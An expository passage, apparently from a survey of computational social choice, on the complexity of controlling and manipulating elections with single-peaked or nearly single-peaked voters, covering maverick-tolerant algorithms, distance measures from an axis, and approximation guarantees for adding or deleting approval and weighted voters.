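To estimate candidate p's chances, a forecaster needs to count the sets of added voters that make p win, which can be harder than finding one such set. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* shows that for 2-approval with unrestricted votes, every decision problem about adding or deleting voters can be solved in polynomial time, but the counting versions are #P-complete, that is, as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

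A connection with matchings makes this plausible. Suppose p leads every rival by two points, and each unregistered voter approves two rivals. We can draw each rival as a dot and each voter as a line joining the two rivals they approve. Candidate p still wins alone exactly when no rival gains more than one point, which means that no two added voters approve the same rival. Finding a set of voters that keeps p winning is trivial, since the chair can add nobody. Counting the sets of a given size means counting the matchings of that size in a graph, which is #P-hard in general, even when the matchings must include every dot.

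On an axis, each voter approves two neighbours, so the lines joining approved pairs all lie along a single path and a program can count from one end to the other. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* gives polynomial-time counting algorithms for t-approval with any fixed t. It leaves the case of single-peaked approval ballots open, after attempts to find both an algorithm and a hardness proof. The greedy method finds one successful set of minimum size but gives no way to count the others.

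### A rule that becomes harder on an axis

As we saw, requiring votes to be single-peaked cannot make an easy control problem hard. In manipulation, however, the manipulators' own votes must also be single-peaked, which can rule out an easy way to win.

Faliszewski and colleagues built an artificial rule on this idea. It uses approval ballots, and candidates' names may encode logical formulas. With three or more candidates, everyone wins if the ballots fit no axis. If they do fit one, everyone wins if the alphabetically first name encodes a satisfiable formula and at least one ballot approves nobody. Otherwise, nobody wins.

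When votes are unrestricted, three manipulators can always succeed by each approving a different pair of the first three candidates. No axis fits all three ballots, so everyone wins, including p. When votes must be single-peaked, the manipulators cannot cast these ballots together, and they can succeed only if the formula has a solution, which is NP-complete to decide.

The paper calls the rule "highly unnatural", and even determining its winner requires solving the formula problem. It conjectures that no existing, natural rule behaves this way. Menon and Larson later found a counterexample with short ballots in veto elimination, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest veto score. Weighted manipulation of this rule then takes polynomial time for unrestricted votes but is NP-complete for single-peaked votes. The counterexample depends on how single-peakedness is defined for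 votes with ties. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that the increase in complexity disappears under the standard and single-plateaued definitions.

### What to check before relying on an axis

Even when the ballots fit an axis, one has to check that an algorithm exists for the voting rule in use, that it handles any weights, and that its definition of single-peaked covers the ballots voters may cast before concluding that a chair or a group of manipulators can compute a plan.

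A chair can find the best candidates to delete in a single-peaked plurality election in polynomial time, but the problem changes if each party must nominate exactly one of its members. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that deciding whether some choice of nominees makes a given party's nominee win is then NP-complete. Neeldhara Misra showed that this holds even if no party has more than two potential nominees and the votes are both single-peaked and single-crossing. This is probably because members of the same party can be far apart on the axis, so an algorithm that works from one end to the other cannot settle each part separately.

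Hardness can also depend on how the votes are written down. *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) studies a chair who adds or deletes parties to help a coalition under plurality, with voters who rank parties by their distance from an ideal point. If the chair also wants to help a favoured party, the problem is NP-hard when the input gives the votes in compact form, but takes polynomial time when it lists every vote separately. As with shareholders' weights, this hardness arises only when the numbers are very large, so it does not protect an electorate small enough to list voter by voter.

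## Elections in which some voters do not fit the axis

The exact algorithms for single-peaked elections assume that every ballot fits the axis, and a single ballot can break that assumption. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2017) describes an election in which many voters rank a > b > c > d and many others rank d > c > b > a. These votes fit only the axis a, b, c, d and its mirror image. If one more voter ranks a > b > d > c, no axis fits, although the new ballot differs from the first group's only in the order of c and d. Elkind and colleagues suggest that in a vote on tax rates, such a voter may have been confused, may not know what a tax is, or may hold an unusual theory of taxation.

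Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* that many control problems that are easy for single-peaked electorates stay easy when a few voters do not fit the axis. Whether the hardness returns depends on the problem and on what counts as "a few". Anyone relying on an NP-hardness result therefore needs to check both.

### Measuring the distance from an axis

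The simplest measure is the number of mavericks, meaning voters whose ballots do not fit the axis. It works for both rankings and approval ballots. The other measures apply only to rankings:

- Dodgson-k allows up to k swaps of neighbouring candidates in each voter's ranking to make it fit.
- PerceptionFlip-k allows up to k swaps of neighbouring candidates on the axis, chosen separately for each voter, as if voters saw the candidates' positions slightly differently.
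- Swoon lets each voter put any one candidate first, perhaps because of religion or hairstyle, as long as the rest of the ranking fits the axis without that candidate.
- Single-peaked width bundles candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, such as near-identical proposals. If the votes are single-peaked once each bundle counts as one candidate, the width is the size of the largest bundle minus one.

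Erdélyi and colleagues compare several measures on an election with 202 voters. One hundred rank a > b > c > d > e, another hundred rank the reverse, one ranks a > b > c > e > d and one ranks e > d > c > a > b. The table also shows how hard each distance is to compute, first when the axis is unknown and then when it is given.

| Measure | Distance in the example | Axis unknown | Axis given |
|---|---|---|---|
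| Mavericks | 2 | NP-complete | easy |
| Candidates to delete | 2 | easy | easy |
| Swaps in all ballots together | 2 | NP-complete | easy |
| Swaps per ballot | 1 | NP-complete | easy |
| Additional axes needed | 1 | NP-complete | easy |
| Single-peaked width | 1 | easy | easy |

An election can be close to an axis by one measure and far from it by another. If every ballot is one swap away from fitting, the distance in swaps per ballot is 1, but every voter is a maverick. Conversely, an election may have only one maverick, whose ballot needs many swaps to fit.

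Dodgson-k and PerceptionFlip-k are different conditions, although Erdélyi and colleagues state that they are the same. For example, take the axis a, b, c, d and the ballot c > a > d > b. Swapping the adjacent candidates a and b on the axis gives b, a, c, d, which the ballot fits. Making the ballot fit the original axis instead takes two swaps of adjacent candidates in the ballot. The control results below have separate proofs for the two conditions, so they do not depend on the claimed equivalence.

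Even one maverick can bring back majority cycles. Suppose 50 voters rank a > b > c and 50 rank c > a > b. Both rankings fit the axis b, a, c. If one maverick ranks b > c > a, then a beats b by 100 votes to 1, b beats c by 51 to 50, and c beats a by 51 to 50. However, Erdélyi and colleagues proved that when the width is 1, some candidate still beats or ties every other.

### Finding the best axis

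If the axis is known, the mavericks can be counted in one pass through the ballots. If it isn't, the problem is to find the largest group of voters who fit a common axis. Erdélyi and colleagues proved this NP-complete with a reduction from Clique, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Their election has one voter and four candidates for each point. Two voters' rankings of these candidates conflict exactly when their points are not linked, so a group of voters fits a common axis only if their points are all linked.

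Despite this hardness, we can find the mavericks quickly when there are few of them. If the votes are not single-peaked, some two or three of them cannot all fit the same axis, so at least one of those voters must be a maverick. We can delete each of these voters in a separate branch, test the remaining votes, and repeat if they are still not single-peaked. With at most k mavericks, this takes at most 3^k branches, or 59,049 for ten mavericks.

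Deleting candidates is easier because an algorithm can build the axis from the ends inwards, as in the exact test. Whether another candidate fits depends only on the two innermost candidates already placed on each side, so the algorithm keeps only the longest partial axis for each set of these four. Its running time grows as nm⁶ for n voters and m candidates, and Erdélyi and colleagues report that a 2016 thesis reduced this to nm³. But for single-crossing votes, Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the fewest candidates to delete is hard even when the order of the voters is given.

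*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the total number of swaps, d, in time that grows as 6^d multiplied by a polynomial. Whether d could be computed quickly when it is small had been an open question until then. The algorithm looks for one of the small conflicts that rule out an axis. Each conflict consists of six comparisons between pairs of candidates, at least one of which must be reversed, so the algorithm tries reversing each of the six and repeats.

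Ten swaps give up to 60 million branches, but d is the total number of swaps across all voters, so if 96 voters each need one swap, the bound exceeds 10^74. With eight candidates, trying all 20,160 axes is much quicker. In the paper's timing tests on a different pattern, caterpillar group-separable votes, this general method was also slower than trying every possibility.

### Voter control with a few mavericks

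To add approval voters when some do not fit the axis, Faliszewski and colleagues try every possible choice of mavericks from the pool. For each choice, their algorithm

- adds the chosen mavericks and reduces the limit k by their number,
- removes all other mavericks from the pool, and
- runs the exact single-peaked algorithm on the voters who remain.

If some set of additions makes p win, one of these choices matches the mavericks in that set, and the exact algorithm then finds enough other voters to add.

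Suppose the axis is p, a, b, and the registered voters give 2 approvals to p and 3 each to a and b. The pool has two mavericks, who approve p and b but not a, and two voters who approve p and a. Only the mavericks help p gain on a, so control is impossible without them. If the algorithm adds both mavericks, p has 4 approvals, a has 3 and b has 5. The exact algorithm then adds the other two voters, and p wins with 6 approvals to 5 each for a and b.

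The exact algorithm requires only that p's supporters in the pool fit the axis, so only the mavericks among them add to the computation. Faliszewski and colleagues replace each registered maverick with single-approval voters, one for each candidate the maverick approves. This leaves the candidates' approval totals unchanged, and a ballot with one approval fits any axis.

When the chair deletes voters, the exact algorithm can handle the mavericks who remain by marking them as undeletable, because its greedy argument requires only the deletable voters to fit the axis. Faliszewski and colleagues report that the method also works when the chair can add and delete voters at the same time.

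Each additional maverick doubles the number of choices, so ten mavericks require 1,024 runs of the exact algorithm, twenty about a million and forty about a trillion. The total time stays polynomial if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size N (log₂ N is about 20 for an input of a million entries), because with at most c log₂ N mavericks there are at most N^c choices.

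Two shortcuts can make larger numbers of mavericks manageable. If the chair may add at most five voters, the algorithm can skip any choice of more than five mavericks. This reduces the choices for forty mavericks from about a trillion to 760,099. Mavericks with identical ballots are interchangeable, so the algorithm only needs to consider how many to choose from each group. If forty mavericks cast four different ballots, ten of each, there are 11^4 = 14,641 choices.

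Control problems under Condorcet voting also remain tractable with a logarithmic number of mavericks. Mavericks can create cycles, however, so the chair must check that p beats each rival separately instead of just counting the voters on each side of p. If a voter fits the axis and has a favourite to the left of p, the candidates this voter prefers to p form an unbroken run just to the left of p. The shorter the run, the more rivals the voter helps p against. A moderate voter may therefore be more useful to p than one at the far end of the axis, whereas without mavericks the two could be equally useful.

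The algorithm therefore starts by adding voters who rank p first. For each choice of mavericks, it tries every way of dividing the remaining additions between the two sides and takes the voters with the shortest runs from each side. With 100 additions left, there are 5,151 divisions, so ten mavericks lead to about five million tests. The algorithm deletes voters the same way, but takes those with the longest runs first.

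### Candidate control with a few mavericks

Under plurality, mavericks require more work because the chair chooses which candidates run but not whether the mavericks vote. The choice of candidates determines whom each maverick votes for, so Faliszewski and colleagues guess each maverick's vote in advance.

When the chair adds candidates, the algorithm requires the guessed candidates to run and rules out adding anyone whom a maverick prefers to that maverick's guessed candidate. It then replaces each maverick's ballot with one that fits the axis and ranks the guessed candidate first, so the exact algorithm can solve the resulting problem. When the chair deletes candidates, the algorithm deletes everyone whom a maverick ranks above their guessed candidate and marks the guessed candidates as undeletable.

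This solves the 20-voter election in which the exact algorithm wrongly reported that one deletion could not make p win. The axis is a, b, p, c, d, but the four supporters of a rank a > p > b > c > d. Their ballots are identical, so their votes always go to the same candidate and there are only five guesses. If the guess is p, the chair must use the one allowed deletion on a, and p wins with 9 votes.

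If the mavericks' ballots differ, m candidates and k mavericks give up to m^k guesses. With 20 candidates, five mavericks require up to 3.2 million guesses and ten require up to about 10 trillion. The number of guesses is polynomial in the size of the election for any fixed k, but not if k grows as the logarithm of the input size N, because m^(log N) eventually exceeds every fixed power of N. The theorem for candidate control therefore covers only a constant number of mavericks, while the theorems for voter control allow a logarithmic number.

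### When every voter may be slightly off the axis

The guessing method is useless if every ballot contains a small error, but a weaker version of the locality lemma may still hold. Faliszewski and colleagues call a plurality election k-local if each candidate's score depends only on the k nearest running candidates on each side. Single-peaked elections are 1-local. If every ballot is within k swaps of fitting the axis, the election is (k + 1)-local.

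To see why, suppose a voter prefers c to the k + 1 nearest running candidates on each side, but their favourite is x, further along the axis. The k + 1 candidates nearest c on that side then lie between c and x, and the voter ranks them below both. Each is in a valley, and the ballot cannot fit until that candidate moves above c or x. This takes at least one swap per candidate, which exceeds the k swaps allowed. So no such favourite exists, and checking the nearest k + 1 candidates on each side is enough. The argument also works for swaps on the axis, because each of those candidates would have to move out of the stretch between c and x.

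The algorithm for adding candidates then works much as before, except that it guesses k neighbours on each side of p instead of one, and tracks k neighbours on each side of every other candidate. Similar algorithms exist for deleting candidates and for destructive control.

The running time rises quickly with the number of swaps. If p stands in the middle of 41 candidates, there are 400 ways to choose one neighbour on each side. Allowing one swap per ballot means choosing two neighbours on each side, which can be done in 36,100 ways. Allowing three swaps means choosing four, which can be done in 23 million ways. The running time is polynomial for any constant number of swaps, but the method is practical only when that number is small.

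Swoon electorates have no such locality, because a voter's favourite can be anywhere on the axis. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that control by adding or deleting candidates under plurality is NP-complete for these electorates. Their proof relies on the fact that a swooning voter can rank any two candidates first and second. The first is the candidate the voter swoons over, and the second is the voter's favourite among the rest, whose ranking fits the axis.

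The proof for adding candidates again starts from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, with 3k elements. Each element is a rival of p, and each subset is a candidate whom the chair may add. At the start, each rival leads p by k votes, and p leads another candidate, d, by k votes. Adding a subset's candidate takes 2k votes from each of the three rivals in that subset and one vote from p.

After more than k additions, p would fall behind d. Any rival who loses no votes also stays ahead of p. So p can tie for first place only if at most k subsets cover all 3k elements, which means they form an exact cover.

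The same proof works if each ballot may be up to m − 2 swaps away from fitting the axis, since m − 2 swaps can move any candidate up to second place. Candidate control under plurality is therefore easy when the number of swaps allowed per ballot is constant, and NP-complete when it is m − 2.

### How many mavericks are too many

Candidate control under plurality is also NP-complete if the number of mavericks may grow as any fixed power of the input size, however small. With the power 1/2, an input of a million symbols could have 1,000 mavericks. To prove the result, Faliszewski and colleagues start with the hard election above and add groups of voters who fit the axis. Each group gives every standing candidate one vote, so the gaps between those candidates do not change, and the added voters never switch to a new candidate. Enough of these groups can make the mavericks as small a share of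 the electorate as we like, so the problem can remain hard even when 99% of voters fit an axis.

A similar argument works for adding voters under approval voting. We can take an election from the Set Cover reduction and enlarge the pool with voters who approve nobody, since they fit every axis and do not affect the result. There is still a gap between the number of non-fitting voters in this hardness argument and the logarithmic number that the algorithm can handle. For numbers in the gap, such as (log N)², Faliszewski and colleagues conjecture that the problems are complete for certain classes between P and NP.

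With three candidates and single-peaked preferences, weighted manipulation is easy under Borda and veto, but Faliszewski and colleagues proved that it becomes NP-complete again if even one voter may be a maverick. Under Borda, if every voter fits the axis and p stands between a and b, then a and b cannot both be ahead of p. A heavily weighted maverick who ranks p last can put both ahead. The manipulators must then divide the weight of their second-place votes exactly between a and b, so this hardness too comes from the Partition problem and requires very large weights.

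Under veto, adding candidates can make the problem easy again. Each voter who fits the axis vetoes one of the two candidates at its ends, and each maverick can veto at most one other candidate. With m candidates and fewer than m − 2 mavericks, some candidate therefore receives no vetoes, so p can win or tie only if no honest voter vetoes p. With five candidates, the problem is easy with two mavericks but NP-complete with three mavericks.

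### How far real ballots are from an axis

According to Elkind and colleagues, Mattei and Walsh reported in 2017 that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contained no single-peaked elections with complete rankings. It is more useful for a chair to ask how close real elections come to being single-peaked.

Boehmer and Schaar counted the different favourites among voters in their elections with 30 voters and 15 candidates. In elections that needed up to 19 voters or up to six candidates deleted to fit an axis, the voters had on average fewer than two different favourites. So the elections close to an axis, like those that fit one exactly, were mostly ones in which the voters largely agreed. Even among the voters who remained after deleting the mavericks, the average number of favourites rose only from about 1 in elections that needed no deletions to about 1.7 in those that needed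 27. These elections provide little evidence about contested ones, where a chair has most reason to interfere.

Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) measured total swaps instead, mainly in artificial elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. Fewer than five swaps per voter were enough to make any election in their main collection group-separable, while two rankings of eight candidates can be up to 28 swaps apart. But control by adding or deleting candidates under plurality stays NP-hard even when votes are group-separable. In a larger sample, single-peaked elections were the closest of four patterns mainly when voters' rankings were copies of one shared ranking with low or moderate noise.

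A chair could replace the real ballots with the nearest single-peaked ones and run the exact algorithm on those, but would need to test any plan on the original ballots, because the replacement alone changes the winner in many elections. The same experiments compared the winners before and after replacing the ballots with the nearest ones that fit each pattern. At least one original winner still won in at least half of the cases overall, and single-peaked replacements did best under plurality.

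In small electorates, the method for voter control can handle a large share of mavericks, but it is hardly needed. With 19 mavericks among 30 voters, it needs at most 524,288 runs. A computer can also check all of the roughly one billion subsets of 30 voters without any axis. In large electorates, the limit on mavericks is strict. If 10,000 voters cast approval ballots on ten candidates, the input has about 100,000 entries, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 17. If 1% of those voters are mavericks whom the chair might add or delete, there are about 10^30 ways to choose among these 100 mavericks, unless many of them cast the same ballot.

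Faliszewski and colleagues cite studies of American elections with few candidates in which most voters fit a left-right axis. These guarantees require more than that, because if a fixed share of voters are mavericks, their number grows in proportion to the electorate. Real electorates probably contain both mavericks and swooners, as the same paper acknowledges, but its theorems treat the two separately. The tolerance for mavericks is most likely to be useful to a party adding approval voters from a list of its own supporters, because only the mavericks on that list count towards the limit.

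## Approximating the smallest successful control action

If a list of supporters contains too many mavericks for the exact methods, a chair can settle for a plan that makes p win but may use more voters than necessary. Under approval voting, polynomial-time algorithms can find such plans and guarantee a limit on how much larger than necessary they are. Bui and colleagues found surprisingly little research on such algorithms for control, even though approximation is well studied for manipulation and bribery (paying voters to change their ballots).

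### From a yes-or-no question to the smallest plan

In the control problems so far, the input includes a limit k, and the answer is yes or no. The optimisation version has no limit, and the goal is to find the smallest set of voters whose addition, or deletion, makes p win. An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a set that works whenever one exists. It has approximation ratio r if its set is always at most r times as large as the smallest one. For example, if adding six voters is enough, an algorithm with ratio 2 returns at most 12.

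The ratio is a worst-case guarantee, so the algorithm may do much better on most elections. It can be a fixed number or grow with the size of the election. Computer scientists classify optimisation problems by how fast it has to grow:

| Class | Ratio that some polynomial-time algorithm guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| APX | a constant | Vertex Cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link (ratio 2) |
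| Log-APX | at most a constant times the logarithm of the input size | Set Cover |
| Poly-APX | at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size | making p win under plurality by deleting candidates |

Each class includes the ones above it, and all three are different unless P = NP. "At most a constant times log m" is usually written O(log m).

Before looking for a small plan, the chair needs to know whether any plan works, which is easy to check under approval voting. Adding one of p's supporters never lets a rival gain on p, so if p does not win after the chair adds every supporter in the pool, no other additions will help. For deletions, the chair can test removing every voter who doesn't approve p. Then p wins alone unless all of p's supporters also approve the same rival.

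### Approximating the winning margin instead

In 2008, Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, proposed a different goal. They fix the attacker's resources and measure how much an action improves p's margin, which is p's score minus the score of the strongest rival. For an action s in an election E, the measure is

β(E, s) = p's margin after s − p's margin before s.

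A factor-c algorithm achieves at least 1/c of the largest possible improvement. Performance is measured by improvement because attackers can often only guess how people will vote, and a larger margin leaves more room for error.

The two goals offer a chair different guarantees. Suppose p trails by 10 points, and the best use of the chair's resources would improve the margin by 12. A factor-2 algorithm for the margin may improve it by only 6, so p still loses by 4. A factor-2 algorithm for the number of voters always returns a plan that makes p win, but the plan may involve up to twice as many voters as necessary.

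For weighted manipulation, Brelsford and colleagues found algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best margin, provided the number of candidates is fixed and first place earns more points than second. If a successful manipulation exists, these algorithms also find votes that succeed when one more manipulator is added, whose weight can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the heaviest manipulator's. For Borda bribery in which voters charge different prices, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP.

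"Approximability of Manipulating Elections" concentrates on manipulation and bribery. It describes its measure as suited to almost any kind of interference, but it proves nothing about control and refers readers to separate work by Brelsford on that subject. The measure also requires a voting rule that gives candidates scores, which Condorcet voting does not do.

For adding approval voters, we can work out the answer from the Set Cover election, in which there are no registered voters and each unregistered voter represents a subset. All candidates start with no approvals, so p's margin is 0. Adding k voters makes the margin positive only if their subsets cover every element. If such a cover exists, a factor-c algorithm with a budget of k must find a positive improvement, however large c is, and the voters it adds then form a cover. The algorithm would therefore solve Set Cover exactly, so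 no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any factor unless P = NP. We can still approximate the number of voters to add in these elections within a logarithmic factor.

### Voter control under approval as a covering program

Bui and colleagues obtain this factor by writing the chair's task as an integer program, which minimises a sum of whole-number variables subject to linear constraints. When adding voters, the chair can ignore everyone in the pool who doesn't approve p. Each remaining voter v gets a variable x_v, which is 1 if the chair adds v and 0 otherwise. Let s(c) be the number of approvals candidate c has from registered voters.

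An added voter who approves p but not c moves p one approval closer to c. A voter who approves both leaves the difference unchanged. For p to win alone, p must therefore gain at least s(c) − s(p) + 1 approvals on each rival c who currently matches or beats p. This gives the program

minimise the sum of all x_v, subject to

(sum of x_v over voters who do not approve c) ≥ s(c) − s(p) + 1

for every rival c with s(c) ≥ s(p). Rivals who are already behind need no constraint, because they can never catch up. In the nonunique-winner model, the chair can leave out the "+ 1".

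In the earlier election with rivals l and r, each rival had 3 approvals and p had 2. The pool held one voter who approved only p (voter 1), two who approved l and p (voters 2 and 3), and two who approved p and r (voters 4 and 5). The constraints are

- x₁ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 2, so that p gets ahead of l, and
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, so that p gets ahead of r.

Adding the two constraints gives 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 4. Since x₁ is at most 1, the chair needs at least three voters, the same number as in the plan that the greedy algorithm for single-peaked ballots found.

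The program for deleting voters has a variable for each registered voter who does not approve p. The constraint for rival c adds up the variables of the voters who approve c, and the right-hand side is the same. In the earlier deletion example, p and its three rivals a, b and c all had 3 approvals, so the constraint for each rival requires deleting at least one of that rival's supporters. Deleting the voter who approves {a, b, c} satisfies all three constraints.

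If votes have weights, each variable in a constraint is multiplied by the voter's weight, but the objective is still the number of voters. All these programs are covering integer programs, in which every constraint requires a sum of variables with nonnegative coefficients to reach a minimum. Solving them exactly is NP-hard in general, but their structure makes approximation possible.

Bredereck and co-authors had already reduced the same two control problems to a covering problem in 2020, in the nonunique-winner model. They did not present this as an approximation result, but Bui and colleagues, who had not known of the construction, acknowledge that it essentially gives one.

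### The greedy method and its logarithmic guarantee

The simplest approximation algorithm for unweighted voters is greedy. At each step, it adds the voter who helps p against the most rivals among those who still match or beat p. The analysis of this algorithm uses the shortfall S, the sum of the right-hand sides of all the constraints, which is the total number of approvals p still needs to gain on its rivals. Once S reaches zero, p wins alone.

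Suppose the smallest successful plan adds k voters. At any point, the voters in that plan whom the greedy method has not yet added would together remove the entire remaining shortfall. There are at most k of them, so at least one would remove a k-th of it or more. The greedy method chooses the voter who removes the most, so it does at least as well. After j additions, the remaining shortfall is therefore at most

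S(1 − 1/k)^j,

which is less than 1 once j reaches k ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the shortfall is a whole number, it must then be zero. The greedy method therefore adds at most k ln S voters, rounded up.

The factor ln S grows slowly, from about 2.6 for a shortfall of 14 to 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. In this simple analysis, the factor depends on how far p trails as well as on the number of rivals. Bui and colleagues use a more sophisticated algorithm, from Kolliopoulos and Young (2005), whose ratio for m candidates is O(log m) however far p trails. It also works when voters have different weights.

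Unlike the exact algorithms, these methods do not take twice as long with each additional maverick. They also need no axis, so they work on any set of ballots. However, they do not guarantee that the chair's plan is the smallest.

### An election with 14 rivals

A small example shows how the greedy method can miss the smallest plan. Suppose p has 14 rivals, arranged in two rows of seven, and there are no registered voters. All five voters in the pool approve p. Two of them each disapprove one whole row and approve the other. The other three disapprove separate groups of 8, 4 and 2 rivals, each split evenly between the rows:

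| | Group of 8 | Group of 4 | Group of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4 rivals | 2 rivals | 1 rival |
| Bottom row | 4 rivals | 2 rivals | 1 rival |

Every rival starts level with p, so p wins alone exactly when each rival has the disapproval of at least one added voter. Adding the two row voters achieves this, with p on 2 approvals and every rival on 1. The greedy method instead compares how many of the remaining rivals each voter disapproves:

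| Rivals still level with p | Either row voter | Group-of-8 voter | Group-of-4 voter | Group-of-2 voter | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | group of 8 |
| 6 | 3 | added | 4 | 2 | group of 4 |
| 2 | 1 | added | added | 2 | group of 2 |

The greedy method adds three voters where two suffice, so its ratio here is 1.5. At each step, the voter it chooses helps against just one more rival than a row voter would.

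The smallest plan for this election has two voters, so by the argument above, each greedy addition removes at least half the remaining shortfall. The shortfall therefore falls from 14 to at most 7, then 3, then 1, then 0, and the method needs at most four voters.

The gap widens with more rivals. If we add a group twice the size of the largest and lengthen the rows to match, there are 30 rivals, and the greedy method adds four voters while two still suffice. With two rows of 1,023 rivals each and groups of 1,024, 512 and so on down to 2, it adds ten voters instead of two. Its worst-case ratio therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, and a tighter analysis could not remove that growth.

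### Why a much better ratio is impossible

A better algorithm would find the two row voters, but no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid a logarithmic ratio on every election unless P = NP. The Set Cover reduction matches each successful set of added voters with a cover of the same size, so an algorithm that came within a factor r of the smallest control plan would also come within a factor r of the smallest cover. No polynomial-time algorithm for Set Cover can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of elements unless P = NP.

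Bui and colleagues call a reduction that preserves the ratio in this way a strict reduction. They conclude that adding voters under approval is Log-APX-complete, meaning that it can be approximated within a logarithmic ratio and is at least as hard to approximate as every other problem in Log-APX. Future algorithms may reduce the constant in front of the logarithm but cannot achieve a constant ratio.

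The same result holds for deleting voters, but the proof uses a slightly different election. Each subset becomes a voter who approves the rivals in that subset but not p. Further voters, all of whom approve p, bring every candidate to the same total. For the subsets {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2}, rivals 1 and 2 have two approvals each and rival 3 has one. Two further voters approve p, and one of them also approves rival 3, so every candidate has two approvals. Deleting one of p's supporters cannot put p ahead of anyone, so for each rival the chair must delete at least one subset voter who approves that rival. The deleted voters' subsets therefore form a cover. Deleting the {3} and {1,2} voters leaves p with two approvals and every rival with one.

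As under Borda, this hardness disappears when the number of candidates is fixed, because the chair then only has to decide how many voters to add or delete for each possible ballot.

### Voters with different weights

Voters other than shareholders can also have different weights. Under a system Sweden introduced in 1866, the wealthiest members of rural communities had as many as 5,000 votes. Weights also arise when groups vote as blocks. *Weighted Electoral Control* gives the example of a department whose research groups each vote as a block. The department head can schedule a meeting during one group's main conference, which effectively deletes one voter whose weight is the size of the group.

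Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra count how many voters the chair adds or deletes, not their total weight. They reason that a phone call or a visit can reach a voter of any weight, although they admit that a real campaign might spend more effort on the largest shareholders. They use the nonunique-winner model, so p only has to tie for first place.

Much of the hardness of weighted manipulation came from the Partition problem and required very large weights, but weighted voter control can be hard even with small weights. Adding voters under 3-approval is easy when all weights are equal but NP-complete when every weight is 1 or 3. Deleting voters under 2-approval is NP-complete for any two different weights, such as 1 and 2. A chair therefore cannot always solve these problems efficiently by listing possible totals, as was possible for Partition.

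These proofs use elections with many candidates. If the number of candidates is fixed, weighted voter control under t-approval can be solved in polynomial time. Among voters who approve the same candidates, including p, the chair should add the heaviest first. With five candidates under 2-approval, only four sets of approvals include p, so the chair only has to choose how many voters to add from each of the four groups.

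Under Borda, adding a lighter voter can be better than adding a heavier one with the same ranking. An example in *Weighted Electoral Control* has one registered voter of weight 1, who ranks b > p > a, and two unregistered voters of weights 1 and 2, who both rank a > p > b. Adding the lighter one gives all three candidates 2 points, so p ties for first place, whereas adding the heavier one leaves p with 3 points, behind a with 4.

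This allows a reduction from Partition. The registered voter has weight K, and the pool consists of voters with total weight 2K who all rank a > p > b. If the chair adds voters with total weight L, p has K + L points, b has 2K and a has 2L. So p can tie for first only if L = K. Weighted voter control under Borda is therefore NP-complete with just three candidates.

In the proof, the chair may add the whole pool, so the number of additions is effectively unlimited. Deciding whether any set of additions succeeds is therefore already NP-hard, so no approximation algorithm can have a guaranteed ratio unless P = NP. The paper only conjectures that the existence question is NP-complete for rules such as Borda, but its own reduction proves this for adding weighted voters.

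### Guarantees for t-approval and t-veto

Checking whether a successful control action exists is easy under t-approval and t-veto. For these rules, *Weighted Electoral Control* gives two kinds of approximation algorithm. One uses a covering program, as in the unweighted case, and the other goes through the voters from heaviest to lightest.

| Rule and action | NP-complete when t is at least | Ratio of the covering method | Ratio of heaviest-first |
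|---|---|---|---|
| t-approval, adding voters | 3 | O(log m) | t |
| t-approval, deleting voters | 2 | O(log t) | t |
| t-veto, adding voters | 2 | O(log t) | t |
| t-veto, deleting voters | 3 | O(log m) | t |

The logarithm in the ratio depends on how many rivals a single voter can help p against. An added voter under t-veto disapproves only t candidates, and deleting a voter under t-approval removes approvals from only t candidates, so in both cases the ratio depends on t alone. But an added voter under t-approval disapproves all m − t candidates outside their top t, so the ratio depends on m.

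A ratio of O(log t) is better than a ratio of t when t is large, but it may not be when t is small, because the O notation hides a constant. The ratio of heaviest-first has no hidden constant and does not depend on the number of candidates or voters. For adding voters under 3-approval, heaviest-first guarantees a ratio of 3.

### Adding the heaviest voters first

To add voters, the heaviest-first algorithm

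- discards everyone in the pool who does not approve p,
- goes through the rest from heaviest to lightest, and
- adds a voter if that voter disapproves at least one rival who is currently ahead of p.

It stops as soon as nobody is ahead of p. The version for deleting voters goes through the voters who do not approve p, in the same order, and deletes each one who approves a rival currently ahead of p.

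The proof compares the algorithm with a simple lower bound. For each rival who starts ahead of p, there is a minimum number of voters the chair must add for p to catch that rival, ignoring the others. This minimum is found by adding the heaviest voters who disapprove of the rival first. If M is the largest of these minimums, every successful plan must add at least M voters, because p must catch the rival who requires M.

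When adding voters under t-veto, the algorithm adds no more voters than the sum of the counts for all the rivals who start ahead. For each of these rivals, any successful plan must include at least as many voters who disapprove the rival as the rival's count. Each voter disapproves at most t candidates, so the plan must contain at least 1/t of that sum. The same argument works for deleting voters under t-approval. The 2013 conference version of the paper wrongly claimed that heaviest-first has no constant ratio in these two cases, and later versions correct the mistake.

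Adding voters under t-approval needs a different argument, because one voter may disapprove almost every rival. Suppose that under 3-approval, some rival z is still ahead of p after the algorithm has added 3M voters. Since p gains from every addition, z was ahead throughout, so the algorithm added every voter it reached who disapproves z. If M or more of the added voters disapproved z, they would include the heaviest M such voters in the pool, and p would have caught up with z. So at least 2M + 1 of the added voters approve z.

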